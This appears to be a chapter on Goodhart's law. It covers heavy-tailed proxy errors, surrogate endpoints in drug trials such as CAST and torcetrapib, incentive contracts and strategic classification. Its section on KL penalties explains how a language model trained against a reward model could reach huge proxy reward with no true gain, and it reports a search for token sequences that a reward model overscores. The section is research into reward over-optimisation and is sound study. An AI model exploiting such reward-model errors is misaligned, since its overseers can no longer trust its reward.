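### Heavy-tailed error

Under a normal distribution, very large errors hardly ever occur. An error more than five standard deviations above average occurs about once in 3.5 million cases. Under a power law, the chance of an error larger than x falls only as a fixed power of x. If that power is three, doubling x divides the chance by eight, however large x is.

The next table compares the two kinds of error. Both columns have the same bell curve for the target, the same error variance, and a starting correlation of 0.8 between proxy and target. The power-law error has a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail follows the inverse-cube rule.

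| Cases kept | Average target, normal error | Average target, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| top 10% | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| top 1% | 2.13 | 1.62 |
| top 0.1% | 2.69 | 0.76 |
| top 0.01% | 3.17 | 0.32 |

Selecting only the top 10% gives results too similar to tell the two populations apart. With the power-law error, stricter selection eventually loses nearly all of the gain.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens quite generally. They model optimisation as keeping every case whose proxy exceeds a threshold t, and then let t grow. The expected target returns to its starting level if V and X are independent and three conditions hold:

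- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. For large x, the chance that two independent errors add up to more than x is about twice the chance that a single error exceeds x. In other words, a very large total almost always comes from one very large error.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some power p greater than 1, t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero.

Optimising the proxy then produces no gain in the target. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although it means losing only the benefit of optimisation.

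They also prove that the expected target instead grows without limit if V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. The last condition means roughly that the probability of large errors falls faster than any exponential. Normal errors satisfy it.

A threshold of 10 illustrates the reason for the difference. A case with a target of 0 needs an error above 10 to pass, and a case with a target of 1 needs an error above 9. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.75, as in the table, an error above 9 is more than 20 million times as likely as one above 10, so the case with the higher target is far more likely to pass. Under the inverse-cube rule, an error above 9 is only about 1.4 times as likely as one above 10. At a threshold of 100 under the same rule, one extra unit of target raises the chance of passing by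 only 3%, so the cases that pass have almost the same mix of targets as a random sample.

To turn this into a proof, Kwa and colleagues have to rule out the other ways in which a case might pass. They choose a margin h that grows slowly as t grows, and divide the possible targets into four regions:

- Below −h, the target is unusually bad and the error has to exceed t + h to compensate. Both are rare, so these cases contribute almost nothing.
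- Between −h and h, the tail of the error is so flat that passing the threshold hardly changes the distribution of the target.
- Between h and t − h, target and error both have to be fairly large, which is much rarer than one enormous error.
- Above t − h, the target gets the case over the threshold almost unaided. This is rarer still, because the target has the lighter tail.

Nearly all the selected cases fall between −h and h, where the target is distributed much as it was before selection.

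If the target follows a standard normal distribution, integration by parts gives an exact formula for the same effect. The expected target, given that the proxy exceeds a threshold t, equals the proxy's probability density at t divided by its probability of exceeding t. If the proxy has an inverse-cube tail, this ratio is about 3/t for large t, so it shrinks to zero. The ratio approaches a constant if the tail is exponential and keeps growing if the proxy is normal.

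El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse a case where the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. If the error averages 0.1, the correlation between proxy and target starts at 0.94. As the selection threshold on the proxy rises to 1, the expected target among the selected cases climbs from 0.5 to 0.90. Above 1, it stays at 0.90, and the correlation among the selected cases is exactly zero. Further optimisation is useless, but it doesn't reverse the earlier gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, and reserve "strong" for cases where over-optimisation is harmful.

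The main example of the strong law gives the same target a power-law error. The expected target rises, then falls sharply, and the correlation among the selected cases turns negative. This happens because cases with a lower target need a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot. If the error's density falls as x^(−3.5) and the threshold is 10, selected cases with a target of 0 have an average proxy value of 16.7, while those with a target of 1 average 16.0.

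The expected target rises to a peak and then falls back to the level it would have had with no optimisation, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe this as harm to the goal. Selection cannot push the expected target below that level as long as the error is independent of the target. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an earlier online appendix on the same theorems, explains that for any fixed value of the error, the threshold on the proxy sets a minimum for the target, and imposing a minimum cannot lower an average.

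El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude from their bounded-target examples, as a rule of thumb, that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/r² − 1) can be counterproductive. At r = 0.9 this would rule out selecting much less than the top half, and selecting the top 1% would require r = 0.99995. As a general rule this is much too cautious. With normal errors and r = 0.8, selecting one case in ten thousand is still beneficial. They also describe a milder case, in which the target has a power-law tail too, but a thinner one than the error's. The correlation among the selected then turns negative only when the optimiser keeps about one case in four million, although under the rule it would have stopped at one in 256. If the target has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes more reliable the harder one selects, and the correlation among the selected goes to 1.

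### Errors that depend on the target

Independence is hard to believe in practice. An expert can usually recognise a good research proposal, but someone could write a worthless one that manipulates the expert into approving it. The same feature that makes the proposal bad would also make its score far too high. Thomas, answering criticism of the model online, conceded that independence is "absolutely a strong assumption" and asked for theorems that don't require it.

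Selecting for ever higher proxy scores may yield only a limited gain in the target, even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of the target. Kwa and colleagues show this with an example in which the target, V, follows the standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. If every case had that normal error, the expected target would grow without limit. In the example, only cases with middling targets can have errors, and they dominate the very high scores because a large positive error is much more common than an exceptional target. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected target as 0. It should be 1, since the middling cases with the highest targets need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score, but the gain is still capped at a modest level.

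Dependence between the error and the target can also cause harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a target that is never positive, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the target, and making that variance small enough brings the initial correlation arbitrarily close to 1. But the error's tail is slightly heavier where the target is worse. As selection becomes stricter, it favours the cases with the heaviest tails, so the expected target falls without limit. Checking the error's mean and variance at every level of the target would not reveal the problem.

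They also simulate a less contrived example with 100,000 recommendation algorithms. Each algorithm shows a user a series of items and adjusts them according to the user's feedback, while the user's tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. The designer tests the algorithms on a model of the user that underestimates this drift. Test scores and true satisfaction correlate at 0.8 across the algorithms. The best algorithm yields true satisfaction of 56,539, but the one with the highest test score, 61,099, yields only 986. Choosing by test score therefore misses a huge gain, though it counts as harm only if an algorithm picked at random would average more than 986.

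Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and redefine the labels by where the expected target ends up:

| Label | Expected target as selection tightens | Compared with the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | goes to its highest possible value, although the correlation among the selected goes to zero | continued benefit |
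| Weak | stays below some level short of its highest possible value | a partial gain, a null gain or a limited loss |
| Strong | goes to its lowest possible value | harm |

The weak label is broad. It includes the exponential example that levels off at 0.90 and a target that falls from 0.5 to 0.2 when its minimum is 0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law example, which they called strong in 2024, is weak under the 2025 definition because the target falls only back to its starting level.

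Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence makes little difference if target and error are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the target, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For a high threshold m, the expected target is approximately

E[V | U > m] ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The assumption that a is greater than b guarantees that the fraction is positive. The exact requirement is that a + c is positive, or equivalently that the proxy and target are positively correlated. This is the benign law because, when that requirement holds, the expected target rises for ever, even as the correlation among the selected goes to zero.

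Their second case ends in harm. The target follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0. The error has a power-law tail, and large errors are concentrated among cases with a low target. Formally, given V, the quantity (X/η)^(b−1) − 1 is exponential with rate V, where η is the smallest possible error and b now sets how fast the tail falls. A target near zero makes that rate very low, and a low rate allows enormous errors. The error here is always positive, which inflates every score but doesn't affect the argument. For a very high threshold m, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that

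E[V | U > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1)

which goes to zero, the worst value the target can take.

With η = 0.5 and b = 4, the proxy looks excellent, since its correlation with the target is 0.90 over the whole population. Calculating the expected target at several thresholds gives this:

| Proxy threshold | Share of cases kept | Expected target |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 in 80 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1 in 5,000 | 4.0 |
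| 12 | 1 in 12,000 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 1 in 27,000 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 1 in 64,000 | 0.005 |

Keeping the top-scoring 1 in 80 cases multiplies the expected target value by five, and nearly all of those cases score highly because their target value is high. But very high target values become rare faster than very large errors do, and somewhere between selecting 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 27,000, the expected target value drops below its starting level. A designer who tested the proxy on a few thousand cases would find that it worked very well.

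Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasise that a lighter tail on the error (a larger b) makes the target fall faster as the threshold rises. This is true for a given threshold, but fewer cases pass that threshold when the tail is lighter. At very high thresholds, the share of cases kept and the expected target are both about (η/m)^(b−1). With η = 0.5 and b = 4, keeping one case in a million puts the threshold in this range, so the expected target is about one millionth. With b = 5, keeping the same share still leaves the expected target at about twice its starting level, because more than a tenth of the selected cases pass due to a high target.

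### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers who train a language model on a reward model's score usually try to prevent this kind of over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard version of such training, they maximise the score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. They hope the score will remain reliable if the model stays close to its starting point.

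Kwa and colleagues prove that a heavy-tailed proxy defeats this hope. Their definition of heavy-tailed is that P(U > x) eventually exceeds any exponential decline, so that e^(sx) × P(U > x) goes to infinity for every positive s. For any such reference distribution, some other distribution has as high an average proxy value as you like and as small a KL divergence as you like. To build it, choose a very high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t. Outcomes above t are worth at least t each, so this adds about c or more to the average. The KL cost is roughly

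(c/t) × ln[ (c/t) / P(U > t) ]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises.

Suppose the proxy exceeds t with probability 1/t³. If a model raises the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand, its average proxy value rises by at least 1, and the KL penalty is about 0.013. If it instead raises the chance of exceeding 1,000,000 to one in ten thousand, the average rises by at least 100, and the KL penalty is about 0.003. A chi-squared penalty for the first change would be about 1,000.

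If the target is light-tailed, it cannot rise in the same way, because a small KL divergence allows only a small change in its average. A model can therefore reach an enormous proxy reward under a severe KL penalty while its true reward is no better than at the start. Kwa and colleagues show that the construction works for language models, where each step adds a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. This part of their work does not assume that target and error are independent.

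The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which might let the target rise too. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed level. A model that already earns a large reward from occasional extreme errors can then make those errors more extreme, and keep the divergence fixed by lowering the quality of its other answers. A bounded reward would rule out the construction, but it has a drawback when the target itself has extreme values. For example, if a trading program's reward has upper and lower limits, a gain or loss large enough to reach a limit earns the same reward however much larger it gets.

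To find out whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked close to normally distributed, except for Starling's on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

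Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores unusually high. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output. Llama was so unlikely to write this sequence that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Heavy-tailed rewards would have allowed a much larger gain in reward relative to the KL divergence.

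These results make the KL construction unlikely for the two models, both small by current standards. They do not rule it out, because the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. A light-tailed score is also only indirect evidence about the error, although Kwa and colleagues argue that the total score would rarely be light-tailed if the error were heavy-tailed.

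If the errors were light-tailed and also independent of the target, Kwa and colleagues' theorems would predict that weakening the KL penalty keeps increasing the true reward. In experiments with learned reward models, however, the true reward has eventually fallen. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors depend on the target, since training that favours large errors may also give the model features that people dislike. They suggest trying to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people value, but they do not know how.

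## Changing a proxy that does not cause the target

Selecting high scorers leaves the relationship between proxy and target unchanged, although large errors in the proxy can still mislead the selector. Acting to raise the proxy can fail to improve the target even when the proxy has hardly any error, because the action may change the proxy without changing whatever made the two move together.

### One correlation, four causal diagrams

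In a causal diagram, an arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first changes the second. In the table below, U is the proxy, V is the target, C is a common cause of both, and A is an action that someone takes to raise the proxy by one standard deviation. The proxy and target follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, and d is any direct harm the action does to the target.

| Arrangement | Diagram | Change in the target |
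|---|---|---|
| The proxy causes the target | A → U → V | +0.8 |
| A common cause drives both | A → U ← C → V | 0 |
| The target causes the proxy | A → U ← V | 0 |
| The action also harms the target by a second path | A → U → V and A → V | 0.8 − d |

Until someone intervenes, all four arrangements produce the same records of U and V, and selection works equally well in all of them. A designer who has only those records can't tell which arrangement is the real one.

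In the earlier example, good funding was the common cause of good school buildings and good reading, so renovating the buildings does nothing for reading. Selection can also fail if every candidate has the same amount of the common cause. As Manheim and Garrabrant point out, the proxy and the target are then uncorrelated, so a parent choosing among equally well-funded schools learns nothing about reading from their buildings.

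A thermometer's reading is a proxy caused by its target, the temperature of the room. Holding a match under the thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. Blocking the on-ramps is an example of the second path, because it sped up the highway but also lengthened other drivers' journeys.

The effect also depends on which variable in the causal diagram is changed. Changing the common cause moves both quantities, as when extra funding improves both a school's buildings and its pupils' reading. The remaining correlation comes from other influences, so the proxy may be a poorer guide to further improvement. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe an intervention on an intermediate step between target and proxy. Learning affects exam marks through the answers pupils write. If a teacher dictates the answers, marks rise but no longer carry any information about learning.

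### Evidence from two drug trials

The best-controlled evidence comes from medicine. Waiting for patients to die or fall ill makes a trial long and expensive, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, a marker that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. If researchers assign a drug at random, the groups differ systematically only in their treatment. A randomised trial that records both the marker and deaths therefore shows how intervening to improve the proxy affects the target.

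The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) studied people who had survived a heart attack. Many survivors have extra heartbeats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. Doctors knew that survivors with extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had a plausible mechanism. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that extra beats reduce the amount of blood the heart pumps and can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is usually fatal. The article also reports Holman's argument that the case involved massive sponsorship bias, because drug companies had a financial interest in it.

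Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, but nobody knew whether suppression prevented deaths. CAST tested this with three of them: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to the registry entry on Veeva, 27 centres began enrolling a planned 4,400 patients in June 1987. Patients qualified if they had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms.

Before the random assignment, each patient tried the drugs openly while a portable recorder counted the extra beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by 30 March of that year, and one of the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients were then randomly assigned a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they received. This design should have favoured the drugs, because everyone assigned one had already responded to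 treatment as measured by the marker.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. The final analysis, which NEJM Clinician (1991) summarises, counted 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

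| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs thus increased the deaths from arrhythmia that they were meant to prevent. Non-fatal events, such as fainting, angina and further heart attacks, were equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted only those would have missed the harm.

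Extra beats may have predicted death because both had a common cause, a badly damaged heart. If that were the whole explanation, suppressing the beats would not have changed mortality. The excess deaths suggest that the drugs also harmed patients through a separate mechanism, which the investigators reported they did not know.

The trial continued with moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators changed the entry rules to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias, who would presumably benefit most from suppressing them. They stopped this part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

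Torcetrapib, a later example, is a drug that raises HDL cholesterol by blocking a protein called CETP. People with more HDL tend to have less heart disease. Pfizer, the drug's manufacturer, tested it in 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk, who took a statin either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year, the torcetrapib group's HDL was 72.1% above its starting level, and its LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, was 24.9% lower.

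MDedge reported that Pfizer halted the trial when an interim analysis found 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without. According to NEJM Clinician, the trial was meant to follow patients for an average of four and a half years but followed them for a median of 550 days. In the published results, torcetrapib raised the rate of death by 58% (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%) and the rate of major cardiovascular events by 25% (9% to 44%).

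Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) sets out two possible explanations. Torcetrapib may have had a harmful side effect unrelated to CETP, such as the 5.4 mm Hg rise in systolic blood pressure it caused. Or the HDL that accumulates when CETP is blocked may not work normally, in which case the drug raised HDL levels without the function that had made high levels a good sign. The published results somewhat favour a side effect, because deaths were more frequent among patients with larger changes in blood potassium or bicarbonate, but they don't rule out the second explanation.

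CAST and torcetrapib are famous because their markers failed so badly. They establish that improving a trusted correlate can kill people, but we can't learn much from two such cases about how often it happens.

### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

In 1989, the year CAST stopped testing encainide and flecainide, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter meaning for the word "surrogate". Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, requires that a test for no treatment effect on the marker also be a valid test for no treatment effect on the true outcome. If the outcome is death, this leads to two main conditions:

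λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t)

Here λ is the death rate at time t, S is the marker's history up to that time, and x is the treatment. The equality means that the treatment gives no further information about the risk of death once you know a patient's marker history, and the inequality means that the marker gives some information about that risk. Prentice also excludes the unusual case in which a treatment changes the marker in several ways whose effects on average risk exactly cancel.

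The equality rules out treatments that affect mortality other than through the marker. It failed in CAST. If suppression had accounted for the drugs' whole effect on mortality, and if patients with suppressed arrhythmias were at lower risk, the treated group should have had fewer deaths.

A marker can meet the criterion for one treatment and fail it for another. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. Likewise, smoking records might be enough to compare educational programmes meant to prevent lung cancer, but not to compare drugs meant to prevent it.

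Even for a single treatment, the criterion is hard to satisfy. Suppose researchers want to judge breast-cancer screening by how many women develop "advanced" cancer, instead of waiting for deaths. They have to define "advanced" broadly enough that women without that diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrowly enough that screened and unscreened women with the diagnosis have the same risk.

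If the marker and the outcome each have only two values, good and bad, the equality leads to a simple formula for a randomised trial:

effect on outcome = effect on marker × difference in outcome between patients with good and bad markers

The effects here are differences in the proportion of patients with a good result. If the equality holds, and patients with a good marker do better, a treatment that improves the marker must also improve the outcome. The equality is hard to check, because doing so requires outcome data for the new treatment, which the researchers hoped to do without. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 reporting guideline, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

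When the equality fails, a treatment can make the outcome worse even though it improves the marker and the marker is positively associated with the outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A second path from treatment to outcome can produce it, as CAST suggests, but it can also occur without one.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces an invented example by Chen and colleagues about drugs against arrhythmia. Three in ten patients are vulnerable and need their arrhythmia suppressed to survive, while the rest survive almost regardless of whether it is suppressed. Nobody can observe which type a patient is. The drug affects survival only by changing whether the arrhythmia is suppressed.

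| | Vulnerable (30%) | Robust (70%) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia suppressed, no drug | 98% | 2% | 31% |
| Arrhythmia suppressed, drug | 79% | 99% | 93% |
| Survival if suppressed | 98% | 99% | |
| Survival if not suppressed | 0% | 98% | |
| Survival, no drug | 96% | 98% | 97.4% |
| Survival, drug | 77% | 99% | 92.5% |

The drug raises the rate of suppression by 62 percentage points. Suppression itself raises average survival by 30 points. Multiplying these effects would predict a gain of 19 points in survival, but survival falls by 5. This is because the drug suppresses arrhythmia in patients who hardly need it, and makes suppression less likely in the patients who do. Within each arm, patients whose arrhythmia is suppressed still survive more often than the others, so the association that made the marker attractive is real. (CAST itself probably doesn't work this way,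 because it randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed.)

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the paradox, drawn from work by Parast and colleagues:

- In each arm, patients with a higher marker value are more likely to have a good outcome.
- The treatment makes high marker values at least as common, whatever level counts as high.
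- Among patients with the same marker value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

The invented drug meets the first two conditions but not the last. Among patients whose arrhythmia persists, 97% of the untreated survive, but only about 10% of the treated do. The drug works in nearly all the robust patients, so the treated patients who still have an arrhythmia are mostly vulnerable.

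The last condition again requires outcomes under the new treatment. Yin and colleagues derive a test that does without them, for treatments that act only through a two-valued marker. It uses past data on patients who received the old treatment, the marker results from the new trial, and an estimate of γ, the causal effect of the marker on the outcome. The new treatment must improve the outcome if

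γ > min( 2p₁₁ + p₀₀, q + p₁₁ )

where p₁₁ is the share of patients on the old treatment who have both a good marker and a good outcome, p₀₀ is the share who have neither, and q is the share on the new treatment with a bad marker. In the invented example, the right-hand side is 0.37 and γ is only 0.30, so the test correctly refuses to rule out harm. It isn't enough to know that the marker has a positive effect on the outcome, because the effect also has to be large.

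### Correlated levels and correlated effects

Most evidence for a marker comes from comparing patients, but deciding whether to use it in place of the outcome depends on comparing treatments. A marker can be highly correlated with the outcome across patients even when, across randomised trials, the correlation between treatments' average effects on the marker and their average effects on the outcome is close to zero.

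*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two markers in breast cancer. The first is pathological complete response, meaning that after drug treatment a pathologist finds no invasive cancer in the tissue removed at surgery. The second is disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning. The trial-level R² in the table is the share of the variation in ΔV across trials that ΔU accounts for.

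| Marker | Outcome | Link across patients | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response | survival without relapse or other event | event rate 56% lower with a complete response | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| Disease-free survival | overall survival | correlation of 0.90 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |

The complete-response figures come from 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients who had a complete response tended to have better long-term outcomes, but how much a treatment raised the response rate barely predicted its effect on those outcomes. Critics objected that 12 trials were few and that they compared very different treatments. As Buyse and colleagues argue, these objections don't justify relying on the correlation across patients instead, because it measures something different.

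The two correlations can diverge if the treatment affects survival directly, for example through a lethal side effect. They can also diverge because of confounding. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both the marker and survival, which correlates the two even if a treatment's effect on the marker does not carry over to survival.

The remaining reason, which they consider arguably the most important, is that doctors act on the marker. If a patient doesn't have a complete response, the doctor may prescribe more aggressive therapy after surgery. Suppose a new drug produces more complete responses than an old one. More patients on the old drug then get the aggressive therapy, and if it works, survival may be the same in both groups. The marker can lie on the causal path to survival and still fail to predict the difference between the drugs, because doctors used it to choose later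 treatment.

A strong correlation between effects on the proxy and effects on the target can also weaken. In advanced colorectal cancer, ten trials with 1,744 patients gave an R² of 0.98 between effects on progression-free survival, the time before the cancer grows, and effects on overall survival. At that time, fluorouracil-based drugs were the only second-line treatments. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients, who had more options once their cancer progressed, found an R² of 0.46. The correlation is estimated from the treatments in past trials and the care available afterwards, so it may not hold for a drug with a new mechanism.

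Still, a trial-level correlation can be useful even if the marker doesn't cause the outcome. If treatments of a given kind have always changed the two together, researchers can use a similar treatment's effect on the marker to predict its effect on the outcome. In the breast-cancer trials, it took about 72 months for a fifth of patients to relapse or die, and about 156 months for a fifth to die. Measuring disease-free survival instead of overall survival could therefore roughly halve the wait for a trial's results.

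Regulators often accept markers without evidence of this kind. Wallach, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes*, examined 37 markers that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts in trials of drugs for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, they found no meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several trials) that tested the link with a clinical outcome. For the other 15, few of the published associations were strong. A marker without a meta-analysis may still be reliable, but the published evidence gives no pooled estimate of how well it predicts a drug's benefit. In breast cancer, the FDA accepts complete response for accelerated approval but requires evidence of long-term benefit before it grants full approval.

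### Paying people for a measure

Unlike a drug, people who know how they will be judged can look for easy ways to raise the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant model an incentive as the regulator's metric added to the agent's own goal. The agent then looks for anything that raises the metric, including causes that the regulator overlooked or that had never varied before. These causes contributed nothing to the past correlation, so the regulator could not have found them by studying it.

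The economist George Baker analysed how much such a measure is worth, in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). An employer wants V but can pay only for U. An employee can take two actions, in amounts a₁ and a₂:

V = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + other influences

U = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + other influences

If each action takes a²/2 in effort and the employer pays b for each unit of U, the employee chooses a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. The employee chooses each action for its effect on the measure U, regardless of its effect on the target V. The target then changes by b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂), so how much it improves depends on whether the actions that move U a lot also move V a lot in the same direction.

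Suppose a teacher can put extra effort into teaching or drilling pupils for an exam. A unit of teaching adds 2 to learning and 1 to the exam score. A unit of drilling adds 2 to the score. With b = 0.4, the teacher adds 0.4 units of teaching and 0.8 of drilling, and the score rises by 2. The change in learning depends on whether drilling displaces anything valuable.

| Effect of one unit of drilling on learning | Change in score | Change in learning | Outcome |
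|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 | +0.8 | shortfall |
| −1 | +2.0 | 0 | null gain |
| −2 | +2.0 | −0.8 | harm |

The past correlation doesn't distinguish these cases. If schools had differed only in their pupils' home backgrounds, and a better background had raised learning and scores equally, the correlation between scores and learning would have been exactly 1 in every row. Conversely, a very noisy measure can still give good incentives if people can raise it only by doing something useful, although employees who dislike risk will want compensation for the noise.

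Baker measures the distortion by the angle between (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂). If the employee is indifferent to risk, the best contract based on U achieves a share of the ideal gain equal to the squared cosine of that angle. In the first row, the share is 20%. If learning is worth 1 per unit, paying for scores yields a gain of 0.4 after the cost of effort, compared with 2 if the employer could pay for learning directly. In the other two rows, the best bonus is zero.

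Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer tested such a scheme in rural Kenya and reported the results in *Teacher Incentives* (2010). They chose 50 of 100 primary schools at random for a two-year programme that gave teachers prizes based on their school's results in the district exams. The prizes were worth between 21% and 43% of a typical month's salary. The formula gave a low score to any pupil who missed the exam, to stop teachers from keeping weak pupils away.

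Scores rose on the exams that determined the prizes, but not on other exams. Teachers were absent as often as before, set no more homework and taught in much the same way, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The penalty for pupils who missed the exams led more of the enrolled pupils to sit them, but it didn't reduce the number of children who dropped out of school. The pupils lost their advantage after the programme ended.

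This is close to what the two-action model predicts when drilling raises scores with little effort. The evidence indicates little or no gain in lasting learning, though it doesn't show that learning fell. Random assignment matters here for the same reason as in CAST. Comparing schools by their scores could not have shown how teachers would respond to prizes.

Another agent can also corrupt a proxy by influencing which cases the regulator sees, without an incentive scheme and without changing any individual case. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's metric is the true goal plus an error, X, and the agent knows this. The agent favours cases in which its own goal and X are either both high or both low. For example, a lobby that helps decide which research proposals reach a funder could put forward proposals on its favourite topic that look better than they are, and proposals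 on other topics that look worse than they are. When the funder picks the highest-scoring proposals, most of them will be on the lobby's topic.

### Improvement and gaming

In the Kenyan trial, a measure that responded only to lasting learning would have rewarded better teaching. Its designer would have needed to know which actions affect learning. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that designing measures that reward real improvement requires such causal knowledge in general.

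They consider an institution that scores people on their features, such as an employer who scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source software. Each person knows the scoring rule f and changes their features by the amount a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), the new score minus the cost of the change. The improvement that the rule induces is the average change in the target:

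I(f) = E[V after people respond] − E[V before]

Miller and colleagues say that the rule incentivises improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise. Gaming therefore covers both no gain and harm.

Contributions and skill might be correlated because contributing teaches people to program, or because skilled programmers contribute more. If contributing builds skill, a rule that rewards contributions makes applicants better programmers. If the correlation exists only because skilled programmers contribute more, applicants who contribute more to please the employer gain no skill.

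The theorem says that anyone who can always design a rule that induces improvement, whenever one exists, can also work out the direction of causation. Suppose you know which quantities are directly connected in a causal diagram, but not which way the arrows point. You also have a procedure that takes the data and the costs of changing each feature, and returns a rule that induces improvement or reports that there is none. You can then find the direction of every arrow as follows:

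1. Pick two connected quantities, such as contributions and skill, and treat skill as the target.
2. Give the procedure a cost function under which people can change their contributions freely but find any other change too expensive.
3. If the procedure returns a rule, contributions cause skill. If it reports failure, skill causes contributions, because changing an effect cannot alter its cause.
4. Repeat for each remaining connection.

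Observational data alone do not generally reveal the direction of causation, so no procedure that works only from past correlations and costs can solve every such design problem. The proof assumes that whenever one variable directly causes another, some change in the cause raises the average value of the effect. The assumption holds in a broad class of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It can fail if, for example, the effect is the cause multiplied by a random factor that averages zero.

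A natural shortcut would be to reward only features that cause the target. But as Miller and colleagues show, a rule that uses only an effect of the target can also induce improvement. In their example, one feature causes the target, and the target causes another feature, which is the only one the rule rewards. Suppose these are practice, skill and contributions, and a unit of practice adds a unit of skill. The result depends on how the costs of practice and contributions interact:

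- If the costs are independent, applicants add one unit of contributions and no practice, so their skill stays the same.
- If doing both together is cheaper, for instance because practice produces code that applicants can contribute, they might add half a unit of practice, and skill rises by half a unit.
- If contributing makes practice more expensive, perhaps by using up the same evenings, they might cut practice by half a unit, and skill falls by as much.

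These are the same three outcomes as in the table of teaching and drilling, but here they result from how hard each action is. An institution therefore has to know what causes the target and what people find easy to change. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) extends this work with a learning algorithm that has to account for how people change their features in response to the rule and how those changes affect the outcome.

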